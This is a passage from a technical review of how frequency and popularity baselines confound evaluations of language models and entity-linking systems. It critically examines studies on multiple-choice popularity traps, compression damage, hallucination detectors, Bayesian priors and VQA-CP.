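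The last row is the most useful control because it shows that a model that always gives the right answer scores almost zero. The most frequent companion is often the right answer, so a knowledgeable model might otherwise have looked as if it used the shortcut. The design removes most of this overlap.

A further control used untrained models with random weights, which can't have learned any counts. Their wording effects ranged from −3.5 to 3.6, so a wording effect within that range is weak evidence that a model has learned counts. ALBERT-base's effect of 3.1 is within the range, while the effects for BERT and RoBERTa are well outside it. BERT-base's effects also varied little across 25 versions trained from different random starting points, averaging 9.1 for wording and 17.8 for companions.

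These averages combine relations with very different effects. For capitals, the companion effect averages 58 points over the 25 versions and the wording effect is close to zero. For musical genre, the wording effect is 50 points. For places of birth, the companion effect is only about 2 points.

This is better evidence of reliance on frequency than a plain match between answers and counts, but the estimate is valid only if no unmeasured factor affects both the counts and the answers. Nobody can test that assumption with these data, and Elazar and colleagues did not calculate how much such a factor could change the result, leaving that for later.

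The other weakness is that some of the extra prompts have no knowable answer. One has the form "X has recently moved to ___ from Tel Aviv". Like the neutral sentences in ShadowLink, it gives no clue, so a model that has to answer can reasonably choose a place connected with X. The companion effect therefore includes these guesses as well as real mistakes. The models are also small and old, and the method needs the full training text, which most developers of larger models don't publish.

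### When the wrong options are famous

Multiple-choice questions allow a more direct experiment because researchers can change the wrong options without changing the question. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, did this with 12,210 questions from four existing datasets. For each question, GPT-4o wrote 20 wrong answers, some famous and some obscure. The researchers measured each answer's popularity by its Wikipedia page views from 2015 to 2024. They built several versions of each question, each with one right and three wrong options in random order.

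In the "popular trap" version, all three wrong options are more popular than the right answer. In the reverse control, all three are less popular. Another version uses randomly chosen wrong options, and in another the right answer is "None of the above."

The main results don't include a rule that always picks the most popular option, but the design determines most of that rule's scores. It also determines the scores of a rule that always picks the least popular option. The table compares both rules' scores with the average accuracy of 22 open models, which have 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The last column shows the models' accuracy after correcting for popularity.

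| Version | 22 models | Most popular option | Least popular option | Models after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random wrong options | 42.5% | not fixed | not fixed | 49.6% |
| Popular trap | 43.8% | 0% | 100% | 75.8% |
| Reverse control | 43.3% | 100% | 0% | 45.8% |
| "None of the above" | 14.5% | 0% | 100% | 25.9% |

The models score nearly the same in the trap and the reverse control, and slightly better in the trap. If they were strongly drawn to popular options, their accuracy should fall in the trap and rise in the reverse control. On the largest dataset, EntityQuestions, they average 51.0% in the trap, 44.9% with random wrong options and 44.6% in the reverse control. Of the 22 models, 19 did better in the trap than in the reverse control.

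The reverse control is only partly reversed, because the researchers used the version with random wrong options when a question didn't have enough unpopular wrong answers. This seems to have happened often. On one dataset, the models' choices in the reverse control were on average slightly more popular than the right answers, which would be impossible if the right answer were always the most popular option. But these substitutions can't explain why the trap was easier than the version with random wrong options.

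Abdallah and colleagues suggest that famous wrong answers may be easier to rule out because they fit the question less well. That could be true, but their own check suggests otherwise, since GPT-4o rated the popular wrong answers as slightly more plausible than the others. They use that check to argue that plausibility doesn't affect their results. A model may instead have enough information about famous people and places to rule them out.

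### Figures that random guessing would produce

The case for a strong bias rests mainly on other measures. One is the correlation between being right and the popularity of the chosen option. It averages −0.88 in the trap, so popular choices there tend to be wrong. This correlation results mostly from the trap's design, in which the right answer is always the least popular option.

A simplified case shows the size of this effect. Suppose the four options in every question have popularities of 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the least popular one is right. A model that guesses at random will have a correlation of −0.77. A model that is right 44% of the time, and otherwise picks a wrong option at random, will have a correlation of −0.91. Neither model prefers popular options. Real popularities vary between questions, which would weaken these correlations, but a model without a bias could produce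 about the published average.

The same problem affects the claim that bigger models are no less biased. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the correlation hardly changes between the smallest model and the largest, but accuracy in the trap rises from 37.4% to 57.8%. This 20-point gain is on questions that the popularity baseline gets wrong, because every question in the trap is a minority case.

Abdallah and colleagues also report in their abstract that models choose popular but wrong answers 66% of the time. That figure comes from one model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, on one dataset. They define it as how often a model chooses one of the two most popular options, which random guessing would do 50% of the time. But on EntityQuestions, this share and the model's accuracy add up to between 97% and 99% for all 22 models, which leaves only 1% to 3% of choices for the third most popular option. Even Gemma-3-1B,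 whose accuracy of 24.8% is no better than chance, would have to choose the third option only 2.5% of the time.

It seems more likely that the measure counts nearly all the wrong options as popular, perhaps because their popularity scores often tie. Random guessing would then score close to 75%, which is higher than the model's score.

The comparison between versions is weaker evidence than it first appears, because changing the wrong options changes many answers in both directions. About 29% of the errors in the trap are on questions that the same model gets right in the reverse control, so the model can't simply lack the knowledge. But on EntityQuestions, the popular wrong options helped more often than they hurt. The models were wrong in the trap and right in the reverse control on 14.2% of questions, while the average accuracies imply that they were right in the trap and wrong in the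 control on about 20.6%.

Abdallah and colleagues also asked five models the questions without any options. On the questions they answered correctly, the models were right only 52% of the time in the trap, so they often failed to choose an answer that they could write unaided. The paper doesn't give their accuracy on the same questions with random or unpopular wrong options, so the multiple-choice format is as good an explanation as popularity. One of the models, Gemma-2-9B, scored 33.5% in the trap on the questions it could answer unaided and 33.6% on all of them, which suggests that it has a general problem with choosing a letter.

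### The evidence for a preference

The "None of the above" version gives a cleaner measure because it has one very popular wrong option and two unpopular ones. The models chose the popular option 34% of the time, "None of the above" 11% of the time, and the unpopular options an average of 27.5% each. An even split among the three wrong options would give each about 30%, so the models preferred the popular one only slightly. Some of this preference may come from the popular options being slightly more plausible.

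Stronger models may be more affected. Abdallah and colleagues tested several commercial models on 874 questions from MuSiQue, a dataset whose questions require combining several facts. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 65.1% with random wrong options to 58.7% in the trap, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 62.8% to 55.4%. On the same questions, the accuracy of the 22 open models rose from 35.3% to 36.9%.

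This would be the paper's best evidence that popular wrong options cause errors, because only the options changed, but the published figures are inconsistent. The right answer in the trap is the least popular option, so a correct choice can't also count as a popular one. Yet the shares for Claude Sonnet 4.5 are 58.7% correct and 50.5% popular, which add up to more than 100%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's figures have the same problem, so the results need checking before anyone relies on them. If the accuracy figures are correct, both models still answered more than half of the questions correctly in a test where the popularity baseline scores zero.

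### A correction that favours unpopular answers

To reduce the bias, Abdallah and colleagues multiply the model's probability for each option by a factor that is smaller for popular options:

factor = 1 − b × (popularity of the option / popularity of the most popular option)

The strength b varies between questions, so the researchers fit a small model to predict b, using a tenth of the questions with their right answers. In their worked example, a language model gives a probability of 0.40 to the most popular option and 0.20 to the right answer, which is the least popular. With b = 0.73, the method multiplies these probabilities by about 0.27 and 0.72, giving 0.11 and 0.14, so the right answer now ranks first. A final step lowers the language model's confidence without changing the order of the options.

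This correction raises average accuracy in the trap by 32 points. But always choosing the least popular option would raise it by 56, to 100%, without using the model at all. Falcon-7B, one of the weakest models, rises from 26.5%, about what random guessing would give, to 76.2%. It seems unlikely that the model could already answer half of the questions and failed only because of the options' popularity. Much of the gain probably comes from the correction picking unpopular options, which are always right in the trap.

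The 7-point gain with random wrong options is more relevant to ordinary tests, but it raises a milder form of the same concern. In EntityQuestions, the median right answer is only 9% as popular as the most popular option, so unpopular options have an advantage there too. The gain has not been compared with a rule that always picks the least popular option, or with the same correction applied to random probabilities.

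Warning the models in the prompt that popular options might be wrong had little effect. It raised one model's accuracy in the trap from 45.5% to 48.3% and lowered another's from 42.0% to 37.8%.

### Accuracy on common and rare facts

In 2023, Mallen and colleagues published PopQA, the best-known example of sorting questions by popularity. It asks about some 11,000 entities, from famous to obscure. They found that models recall facts about popular entities more accurately. They measured popularity by Wikipedia page views, which measure how often people look up an entity but not how often it appears in a model's training data.

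In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained 12 small models on English Wikipedia and labelled the entities in every passage, including those referred to only as "the team" or "Buffalo". This let them count how many training passages mention both the subject of a PopQA question and its answer. The table compares their models with other small open models.

| | All PopQA questions | Subject and answer often appear together |
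|---|---|---|
| LMEnt | 7.4% | 66% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 8.7% | 67% |
| OLMo-1B | 10.4% | 66% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 13.9% | 74% |
| SmolLM-1.7B | 14.9% | 73% |

The LMEnt models correctly answered 66% of the questions about frequent pairs but only 7.4% of all PopQA questions, so frequent pairs can make up at most about 11% of the test.

This limit helps explain the differences between models. OLMo-2-1B must have answered at least 6% of the less frequent questions correctly, and SmolLM-1.7B at least 7%. The same calculation gives no lower limit above zero for the LMEnt models, which were trained on far less text. Gottesman and colleagues likewise attribute the gap between their models and the best two mainly to rare facts. Making their own models bigger helped mostly with pairs that appear together more often.

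None of this shows that the models gave popular answers. A model has more chances to learn a fact that appears in many passages, and one that learned those facts perfectly but left the other questions unanswered would produce the same gap. Famous entities can also be easier for other reasons. In AmbER, a word-matching retriever did better on famous people without any information about their popularity. To find out whether popular answers explain the scores, researchers would have to run the popularity baseline and check how many of the models' errors match it.

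*LMEnt* gives more direct evidence about the use of context. New information in the prompt was less likely to change the model's answer about a fact if the fact's two entities had often appeared together in training. This is again a correlation, but we would expect it if frequent facts were harder for the context to override. Such a model could score well on common facts and still often answer wrongly when given a document that contradicts them.

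### Answers that survive damage

Damaging a model is another way to expose its default answers, because the damage removes some of its specific knowledge. In *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order*, Wang and Bagci (2026) damaged eight models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters by adding random noise, setting some of the weights to zero, silencing neurons or removing whole layers. They also compressed the models with three standard methods, which remove weights or store them less precisely.

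When the damaged models made errors, they tended to give frequent answers. When a model gave the wrong capital for a country, that capital was more frequent than the right one in 62% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. In multiple-choice questions, the most frequent wrong option accounted for 48% to 62% of the errors, compared with 33% expected by chance.

The figure for capitals is weaker evidence of a preference for frequent answers than it looks, because damage removes facts with rare answers first, and almost any replacement for a rare capital will be more frequent. The multiple-choice figure avoids this problem because it compares only the wrong options with each other. It suggests a real preference for frequent answers, much larger than the one measured in undamaged models with "None of the above" questions, although the tests differ. Wang and Bagci describe these error analyses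 as exploratory, meaning they didn't commit to them in advance.

They did commit in advance to testing which facts survive damage to the model. For each fact the undamaged model knew, they measured how often it still gave the right answer after damage, and compared this with counts from Dolma, a large public collection of training text. For capitals, survival had a median correlation of 0.42 with the number of times the country and capital appear together. For science questions, survival had a correlation of 0.38 with the frequency of the answer. In a control task where the model only had to find a code in the prompt, the correlation was 0.08. Frequency therefore seems to matter when a model has to remember an answer but not when the answer is in the prompt.

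When the frequency of the country in the question was held constant, facts with more frequent capitals as answers survived compression better in every model, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.70. The country's frequency had no consistent effect when the capital's was held constant. Wang and Bagci think this explains why another 2026 study, which sorted facts by the popularity of the entity in the question, found that compression spares knowledge about obscure entities. PopQA's page views have the same ambiguity if researchers count them only for the entity in the question.

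A damaged model may still get questions with frequent answers right because it stored those facts more securely, or because it lost them and defaults to common answers that happen to be right. If damage makes a model answer "Paris" more often, it will keep getting the capital of France right even if it has lost that fact. A popularity baseline alone can't separate these explanations, but the model's errors can help. If the damaged model also answers "Paris" for many other countries, its correct answer for France is weak evidence that it still stores the fact.

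Wang and Bagci counted frequencies but didn't change them, so their results don't prove that frequency causes a fact to survive compression. The correlation is still useful to anyone who uses a compressed model, because a small drop in average accuracy can hide a much larger loss of rare facts.

### Predicting errors from popularity alone

Because models are less accurate about obscure subjects, popularity can also predict when a model will be wrong. A hallucination detector, a program meant to identify a model's false statements, may therefore appear to measure the model's uncertainty when it is only detecting obscure names.

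Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, 200 about popular entities and 800 about rare ones. It gets 70% of the popular questions right and 10% of the rare ones.

| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Popular entities | 140 | 60 |
| Rare entities | 80 | 720 |

A rule that accepts every answer about a popular entity and rejects every answer about a rare one makes the correct decision in 860 of 1,000 cases (86%), without using the content of the answers. A detector with 87% accuracy would therefore improve on this rule by only one percentage point.

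Part of this score comes from the large number of wrong answers, since rejecting everything would be correct 78% of the time. Researchers often avoid this problem with a measure called AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. Pure guessing scores 0.5 on this measure whatever the share of wrong answers. The popularity rule still scores 0.78:

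(140 × 720 + ½ × (140 × 60 + 80 × 720)) / (220 × 780) ≈ 0.78

The remedy is to test the detector separately on popular and rare entities. Within each group, the popularity rule gives every answer the same rating and scores exactly 0.5, so any higher score must come from something other than that rule.

Wang and Bagci made a similar comparison, but they were predicting which facts a compressed model would lose rather than detecting false statements. They based their predictions on how well each fact had survived random damage. This measure's correlations with survival under the three compression methods were 0.69, 0.71 and 0.58, compared with 0.36, 0.37 and 0.23 for the frequency of the answer alone. With frequency held constant, the measure's correlations were still 0.51 to 0.63, so it captured much more than popularity.

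## When is following popularity right, and when does the check mislead?

Following popularity is right when the context is too weak to outweigh the difference in frequency between the candidates. A system that does this will sometimes be wrong when the less common candidate is correct, which can look like a failure to use the context. The researchers' choice of test items or counts can also make the popularity check misleading.

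### Weighing the prior against the context

In the invented table at the start, "Rome" means the city 95% of the time and the television series 5% of the time. Suppose a message says "Rome was better than I expected", and that people writing about the series are ten times as likely to write this as people writing about the city. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies the prior odds by that ratio:

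odds of series to city = (5 / 95) × 10 = 50 / 95

P(series) = 50 / (50 + 95) ≈ 0.34

The sentence strongly favours the series, but the city is still almost twice as likely, so the city is the better single answer. If both meanings had been equally common, the same sentence would have given the series a probability of 10/11, or about 0.91. With prior odds of 95 to 5 for the city, the context has to favour the series by more than 19 to 1 for the series to be the better answer.

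Now suppose every message contains a clue this strong, which points to the right meaning ten times out of eleven. One system follows the clue and ignores the prior, while another combines the two using Bayes' rule.

| | City messages | Series messages | 95:5 mix | Even mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the clue | 91% | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| Combines clue and prior | 100% | 0% | 95% | 50% |

The system that combines popularity with the clue in each message weighs both correctly, but it always answers "the city", like the popularity baseline. On the 95:5 mix, no system with the same clues could have higher overall accuracy. Zero accuracy on minority cases therefore doesn't prove that a system can't use context.

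On the even mix it does badly because its prior is wrong for that mix. Developers who know what mix to expect can correct this without retraining, by re-weighting each candidate's probability and rescaling the results to add up to 1:

new probability ∝ old probability × (new prior / old prior)

For an even mix, this multiplies the series' 0.34 by 0.5/0.05 and the city's 0.66 by 0.5/0.95. After rescaling, the series has a probability of 0.91, and the system scores 91% on both meanings. This works only if the system's probabilities are accurate and the clues mean the same thing in both mixes.

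The best answer also depends on how much harm each mistake does. If answering "the city" when the series is correct does more than about twice as much harm as the opposite mistake, the system should answer "the series" even when the probability of the series is only 0.34.

Using the prior is a fault only when a system gives it more weight than the evidence and the expected mix justify. If the message mentioned "season two", which might be a thousand times as likely from someone writing about the series as from someone writing about the city, the series would have a probability of 0.98. A system that still chose the city would be relying too much on popularity.

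*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) defends priors on similar grounds. Some researchers remove frequent associations from the training data to stop models from learning shortcuts. The paper argues that models need many of these associations as fallbacks when they are uncertain, for example that people are happy to receive a gift or that Joe Biden is the president of the United States. The second example has been out of date since January 2025, which shows the risk of relying on such fallbacks.

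### Tests built from the baseline's errors

*Strong Heuristics for Named Entity Linking* tests simple rules on people's names in Quotebank, a collection of quotations from the news. One rule chooses the candidate whose Wikidata entry links to the most pages on Wikipedia and its sister sites. The researchers call a name "hard" if this rule gets it wrong, so the rule scores 0% on the 42 hard names. A random choice among the candidates scores 26%.

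Another popularity rule also ignores the sentence but uses PageRank, a score that counts links to a page and gives more weight to links from well-linked pages. It gets 14 of the hard names right, or 33%, which could be mistaken for progress in overcoming popularity. It also gets 15 of the 203 easy names wrong, so its overall accuracy is 82.4%, almost the same as the other rule's 82.9%.

Looking only at hard items can also favour the wrong system. On AIDA-CoNLL, a version of Eigenthemes gets 70% of hard names right, compared with 61% for mGENRE, the multilingual version of GENRE. On easy names, Eigenthemes gets 79% and mGENRE 93%. On an even mix of hard and easy names, mGENRE would lead by about two points.

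A system can even look robust just by avoiding popular answers. The clearest example comes from VQA-CP, a visual question answering dataset. Systems answer questions about images, and the common answers to each type of question differ between the training and test data. If "yes" is the usual answer to "Is there a…" questions in training, "no" may be the usual answer in the test. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) showed that simple rules can exploit this difference. One rule answers at random but gives rare training answers more often than common ones. Another takes a trained model and excludes its top-ranked answer.

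| Accuracy on yes/no questions | Training mix | VQA-CP test |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, at training frequencies | 70% | 26% |
| Random answers, frequencies inverted | 55% | 83% |
| Trained model | 79% | 43% |
| Trained model, first choice forbidden | 44% | 82% |

The best published method in the comparison scored 73% on these test questions, ten points below the inverted random answers. The method of inverting random answers does not use the image, and it gets almost none of the more open-ended questions right.

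Researchers had missed the problem because they usually retrained their systems on another dataset before measuring performance on familiar data. "Yes" and "no" are about equally common in that dataset, so inverting their frequencies makes little difference. Teney and colleagues recommend testing the same trained model on both mixes of answers, and they set aside 8,000 of the training questions for this.

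The same remedy works for names and word senses. Researchers should report results on both a natural mix of cases and a balanced one, so that a score on a deliberately ambiguous collection such as WikToR comes with a score on ordinary text. They should also run the opposite of the popularity baseline, a rule that never gives the most popular answer. If every name has two candidates and the less popular one is always correct, this rule scores 100% without using the context.

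### Contexts that don't settle the answer

Some sentences don't contain enough information to identify the right answer. When people labelled 544 ambiguous names for the Quotebank test, they could choose a correct candidate for only 310. They judged 37 names impossible to determine, and most of the rest had no correct entry in Wikidata. The researchers tested their rules only on the 310, which avoids the problem. But only one person labelled each article, so nobody knows how often a second person would have agreed.

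Tests with automatically generated answers often keep items that can't be answered from the passage. In ShadowLink, for example, about 15% of the passages that people checked lacked sufficient clues. Suppose this share were the same for dominant and minority cases, and a system answered every clear passage correctly and gave the popular answer for every unclear one. It would score 100% on dominant cases and 85% on minority cases, so a 15-point gap would not show that it relied too much on popularity.

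Human scores help show how much of a gap is avoidable. For FreqBLiMP, a test of grammatical judgements with common and very rare words, White and Arase had three native speakers judge 720 sentence pairs, with the option to answer "cannot decide". On the patterns where the models did worse with rare words, the share of "cannot decide" answers rose from 15.6% with common words to 32.5% with very rare ones. When people did decide, their accuracy fell from 97.7% to 87.7%.

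On the same pairs, the models' accuracy fell by 6.7 points. When White and Arase kept only the pairs on which at least two of the three judges chose the intended sentence, the fall shrank to 4.2 points. Removing the doubtful items therefore eliminated more than a third of the apparent weakness. But a person's failure doesn't always mean that an item is unanswerable. With the rarest words, the judges gave an unknown word as the reason for more than half of their "cannot decide" answers, and a model may know words that they didn't.

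Researchers should therefore measure human accuracy separately on dominant and minority cases, giving people the same candidates and context as the system. They could also let the system mark the context as insufficient, as *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* suggests.

### Popularity measures disagree

A popularity baseline's score can depend heavily on how researchers measure popularity. *Strong Heuristics for Named Entity Linking* compares five measures on the same names.

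| Rule for choosing the candidate | Quotebank | AIDA-CoNLL |
|---|---|---|
| Most links to Wikipedia and its sister sites | 82.9% | 58.8% |
| Highest PageRank in Wikipedia | 82.4% | 60.7% |
| Most properties in Wikidata | 78.8% | 53.6% |
| Lowest Wikidata number | 72.7% | 55.4% |
| Highest PageRank in Wikidata | 67.3% | 51.7% |
| Random choice | 35.4% | 16.9% |

A system with 75% accuracy on Quotebank would beat two of these popularity rules and lose to the other three. The small differences among the top rules could be due to chance, since the test has only 245 names. But the full range is nearly 16 points, so whether a system has beaten "the popularity baseline" can depend on which rule is used.

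The popularity measures disagree because they count different things, such as readers' visits, editors' links or facts recorded in Wikidata. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) compares such measures for a large set of entities. How often an entity's name appeared in a sample of Wikipedia had a correlation of only 0.34 with its page views and 0.41 with the number of recorded facts pointing to it.

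For a language model, the most relevant popularity count is how often an entity appears in the training text. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, counted how often 2,000 entities appear in the 7.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) used to train the OLMo models. They compared these counts with Wikipedia page views using rank correlation, which is 1 when both put the entities in the same order.

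| Entities | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| All | 0.755 |
| Most frequent half | 0.408 |
| Least frequent half | 0.101 |

Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the counts and page views agree well overall but that page views become unreliable for rare entities. The overall correlation probably overstates the agreement. For each type of entity, such as people or places, the researchers sampled 5,000 entities but kept only the 200 most frequent and the 200 least frequent. Almost any measure can separate such extremes, and leaving out the middle raises the correlation. For rare people and places the correlation is about zero, so page views are a poor way to rank the obscure entities that long-tail tests are meant to cover.

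They also conclude that the models' own judgements of popularity follow the training counts more closely than they follow page views. Their table doesn't test this directly, because it gives the judgements' correlation with the training counts (0.795 for the larger model) but not with page views.

Link counts also have problems in the long tail, because they work only for entities with Wikipedia articles and enough links to them, as *Machine Knowledge* notes. Some links are misleading too. Many web pages link to individual articles with the text "Wikipedia", so a simple count would record each article's subject as a possible meaning of "Wikipedia".

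### Unpopular or poorly documented

A September 2026 study by Pengpun and colleagues separates unpopular entities from those that are rare in other ways. It uses MERLIN, an entity-linking test in Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese, Tamil and Vietnamese. The system receives a passage with a marked name and an accompanying image, and must give the title of the right English Wikipedia article. The researchers applied 15 measures of rarity, including page views, article length, the number of statements in Wikidata and the number of languages with an article, and listed the rarest 5% of entities on each measure.

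An entity can be rare by one measure and not by another. The article on India's 2016 withdrawal of high-value banknotes had about 36,000 page views in 90 days and had been edited by 980 people, but the event's Wikidata entry contained only 11 statements. The Muttahida Qaumi Movement, a Pakistani political party, had a very short English article but 287 incoming links in Wikidata.

Pairs of lists overlapped by 37% on average, and some by only 10%. These percentages are the number of entities on both lists divided by the number on at least one. For two lists of equal length, a 37% overlap means that about 54% of the entities on each list are also on the other, so the typical disagreement is smaller than the figure suggests. With a 10% overlap, only about 18% are.

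Cultural Pangea, previously the best system on MERLIN, scored 81.1% on the full test. On rare entities, its score fell by 15.4 to 39.9 points, depending on how rarity was measured. The fall was almost the same for page views (37.7 points) and Wikidata statements (37.0). These two figures don't support Pengpun and colleagues' conclusion that poorly documented entities cause a more severe drop than page views would suggest. They do show that page views alone would miss many entities that are difficult for the system.

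The difference between the measures was larger for the researchers' own system, which searches Wikipedia while it reasons. It scored 87.9% overall, 66.1% on entities with few Wikidata statements and 57.5% on those with few page views. It beat Cultural Pangea by 22 points on the entities with few statements and by 14 on those with few page views. A paper that used only Wikidata statements would therefore make searching look much more helpful than one that used only page views.

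None of these drops shows that a system gave popular answers in place of rare ones. The researchers' system made errors on 31.1% of the entities that were rare by any measure and on 8.4% of the others. But confusion with a similar or more specific entity accounted for only 9% of its errors on rare entities and 16% of its errors on the others. More than half of its errors on rare entities were "completely wrong". Some of those wrong answers may have been famous names, but nobody compared them with a popularity baseline.

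It seems best to report several measures of popularity and explain what each represents. For entity linking, a natural choice is to count links whose text matches the name. For a language model's memory, it is to count occurrences in the training data. If the conclusion changes with the measure, the paper should report that.

### Counts from the wrong place or time

Counting answers in the test data gives the baseline an unfair advantage over a system that never saw those answers. In the extreme case, where every name appears only once in the test, the baseline scores 100%.

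Page-view counts from a later date can have a similar effect. If a news article from 2020 introduces an unknown politician who later becomes president, page views from 2026 will make that politician the popular candidate. The baseline then benefits from fame the politician didn't yet have in 2020. Mozafari and colleagues avoided this by counting page views only until 31 December 2024, the cutoff date of the OLMo training text. They give Greenland as an example of an entity whose popularity may have grown a lot since then.

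A baseline can also be too weak because its counts are old or nobody has tuned it. In the forecasting tests, changing how quickly the recurrence rule discounted older facts nearly doubled its score on one dataset. A comparison with the worst setting would have made every learned model look better. Teney and colleagues recommend tuning baselines as carefully as the proposed system.

That tuning must not use the test data. Many methods for VQA-CP were tuned on it because the dataset had no separate data for choosing settings. Teney and colleagues trained a model to avoid answers it could guess from the question alone. Strengthening the penalty for such guesses raised its accuracy from 51.2% to 55.4% on the test but lowered it from 59.3% to 54.2% on the familiar mix. A researcher who chose the penalty by the test score would pick the stronger one and might report better generalization.

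To make a baseline fair, researchers can decide before running the test which source of counts to use, what its cutoff date is, how to look up names and how to break ties. They should choose any settings using separate validation data. If the system will be used on a different mix of cases, both the system and the baseline should use priors for that mix.

### When frequency doesn't predict the errors

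Popularity may also have little to do with a system's errors, as in some grammar tests. In *Word Frequency Does Not Predict Grammatical Knowledge in Language Models*, Yu, Sie and colleagues (2020) tested Transformer-XL, GPT-2 and BERT on hundreds of nouns for people and animals. For each noun and each of ten tasks, they generated 500 sentences and measured how much more probable the grammatical version was than the ungrammatical one under the model.

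The study tested each noun in both the singular and the plural, so that a preference for common verb forms would not raise the score. A model had to prefer "the horse walks" to "the horse walk" and also "the horses walk" to "the horses walks". A model that always preferred "walk" to "walks" would get the first pair wrong and the second right.

Noun frequency explained at most 0.1% of the variation in these scores, even though the most common nouns were more than 10,000 times as frequent as the rarest. Some nouns were still consistently harder than others, and different models often did badly with the same ones. The cause must be something else about how people use these nouns, but Yu and colleagues did not identify it. They also taught GPT-2 and BERT an invented noun, "wug", with only five example sentences. With some kinds of example, the models did about as well on "wug" as on real nouns.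 This fits the idea that a model doesn't need to see a noun often to learn its grammar.

FreqBLiMP seems to contradict this, because accuracy on many of its patterns fell when the words were rare. But Yu and colleagues tested only whether verbs and words like "himself" matched a noun in number. An English noun usually shows its number in its ending, so a model can apply the rule to a word it has rarely seen. White and Arase likewise found that accuracy on agreement stayed stable or improved with rare words.

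Accuracy fell most on sentences that required knowledge of a particular word. "Splicers weren't readjusted" is grammatical because "readjust" takes an object, while "Splicers weren't flounced" is not, because "flounce" normally doesn't. The form of the verbs doesn't show this difference. Rare words lowered average accuracy by 14 points on one set of passive sentences. They lowered it by 7.5 points when the model had to match "himself" or "herself" to the gender of a noun, which the noun's ending often doesn't show.

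The studies also differ in other ways. White and Arase replaced verbs and adjectives as well as nouns, and used newer models. Yu and colleagues left out nouns that a model's vocabulary couldn't represent, which probably removed some of the rarest. Still, the results are consistent if frequency matters mainly for facts about individual words and much less for rules that apply to all words. A system that handles agreement equally well with common and rare nouns could therefore fail on rare names, where it has to identify which person or place the text refers to.
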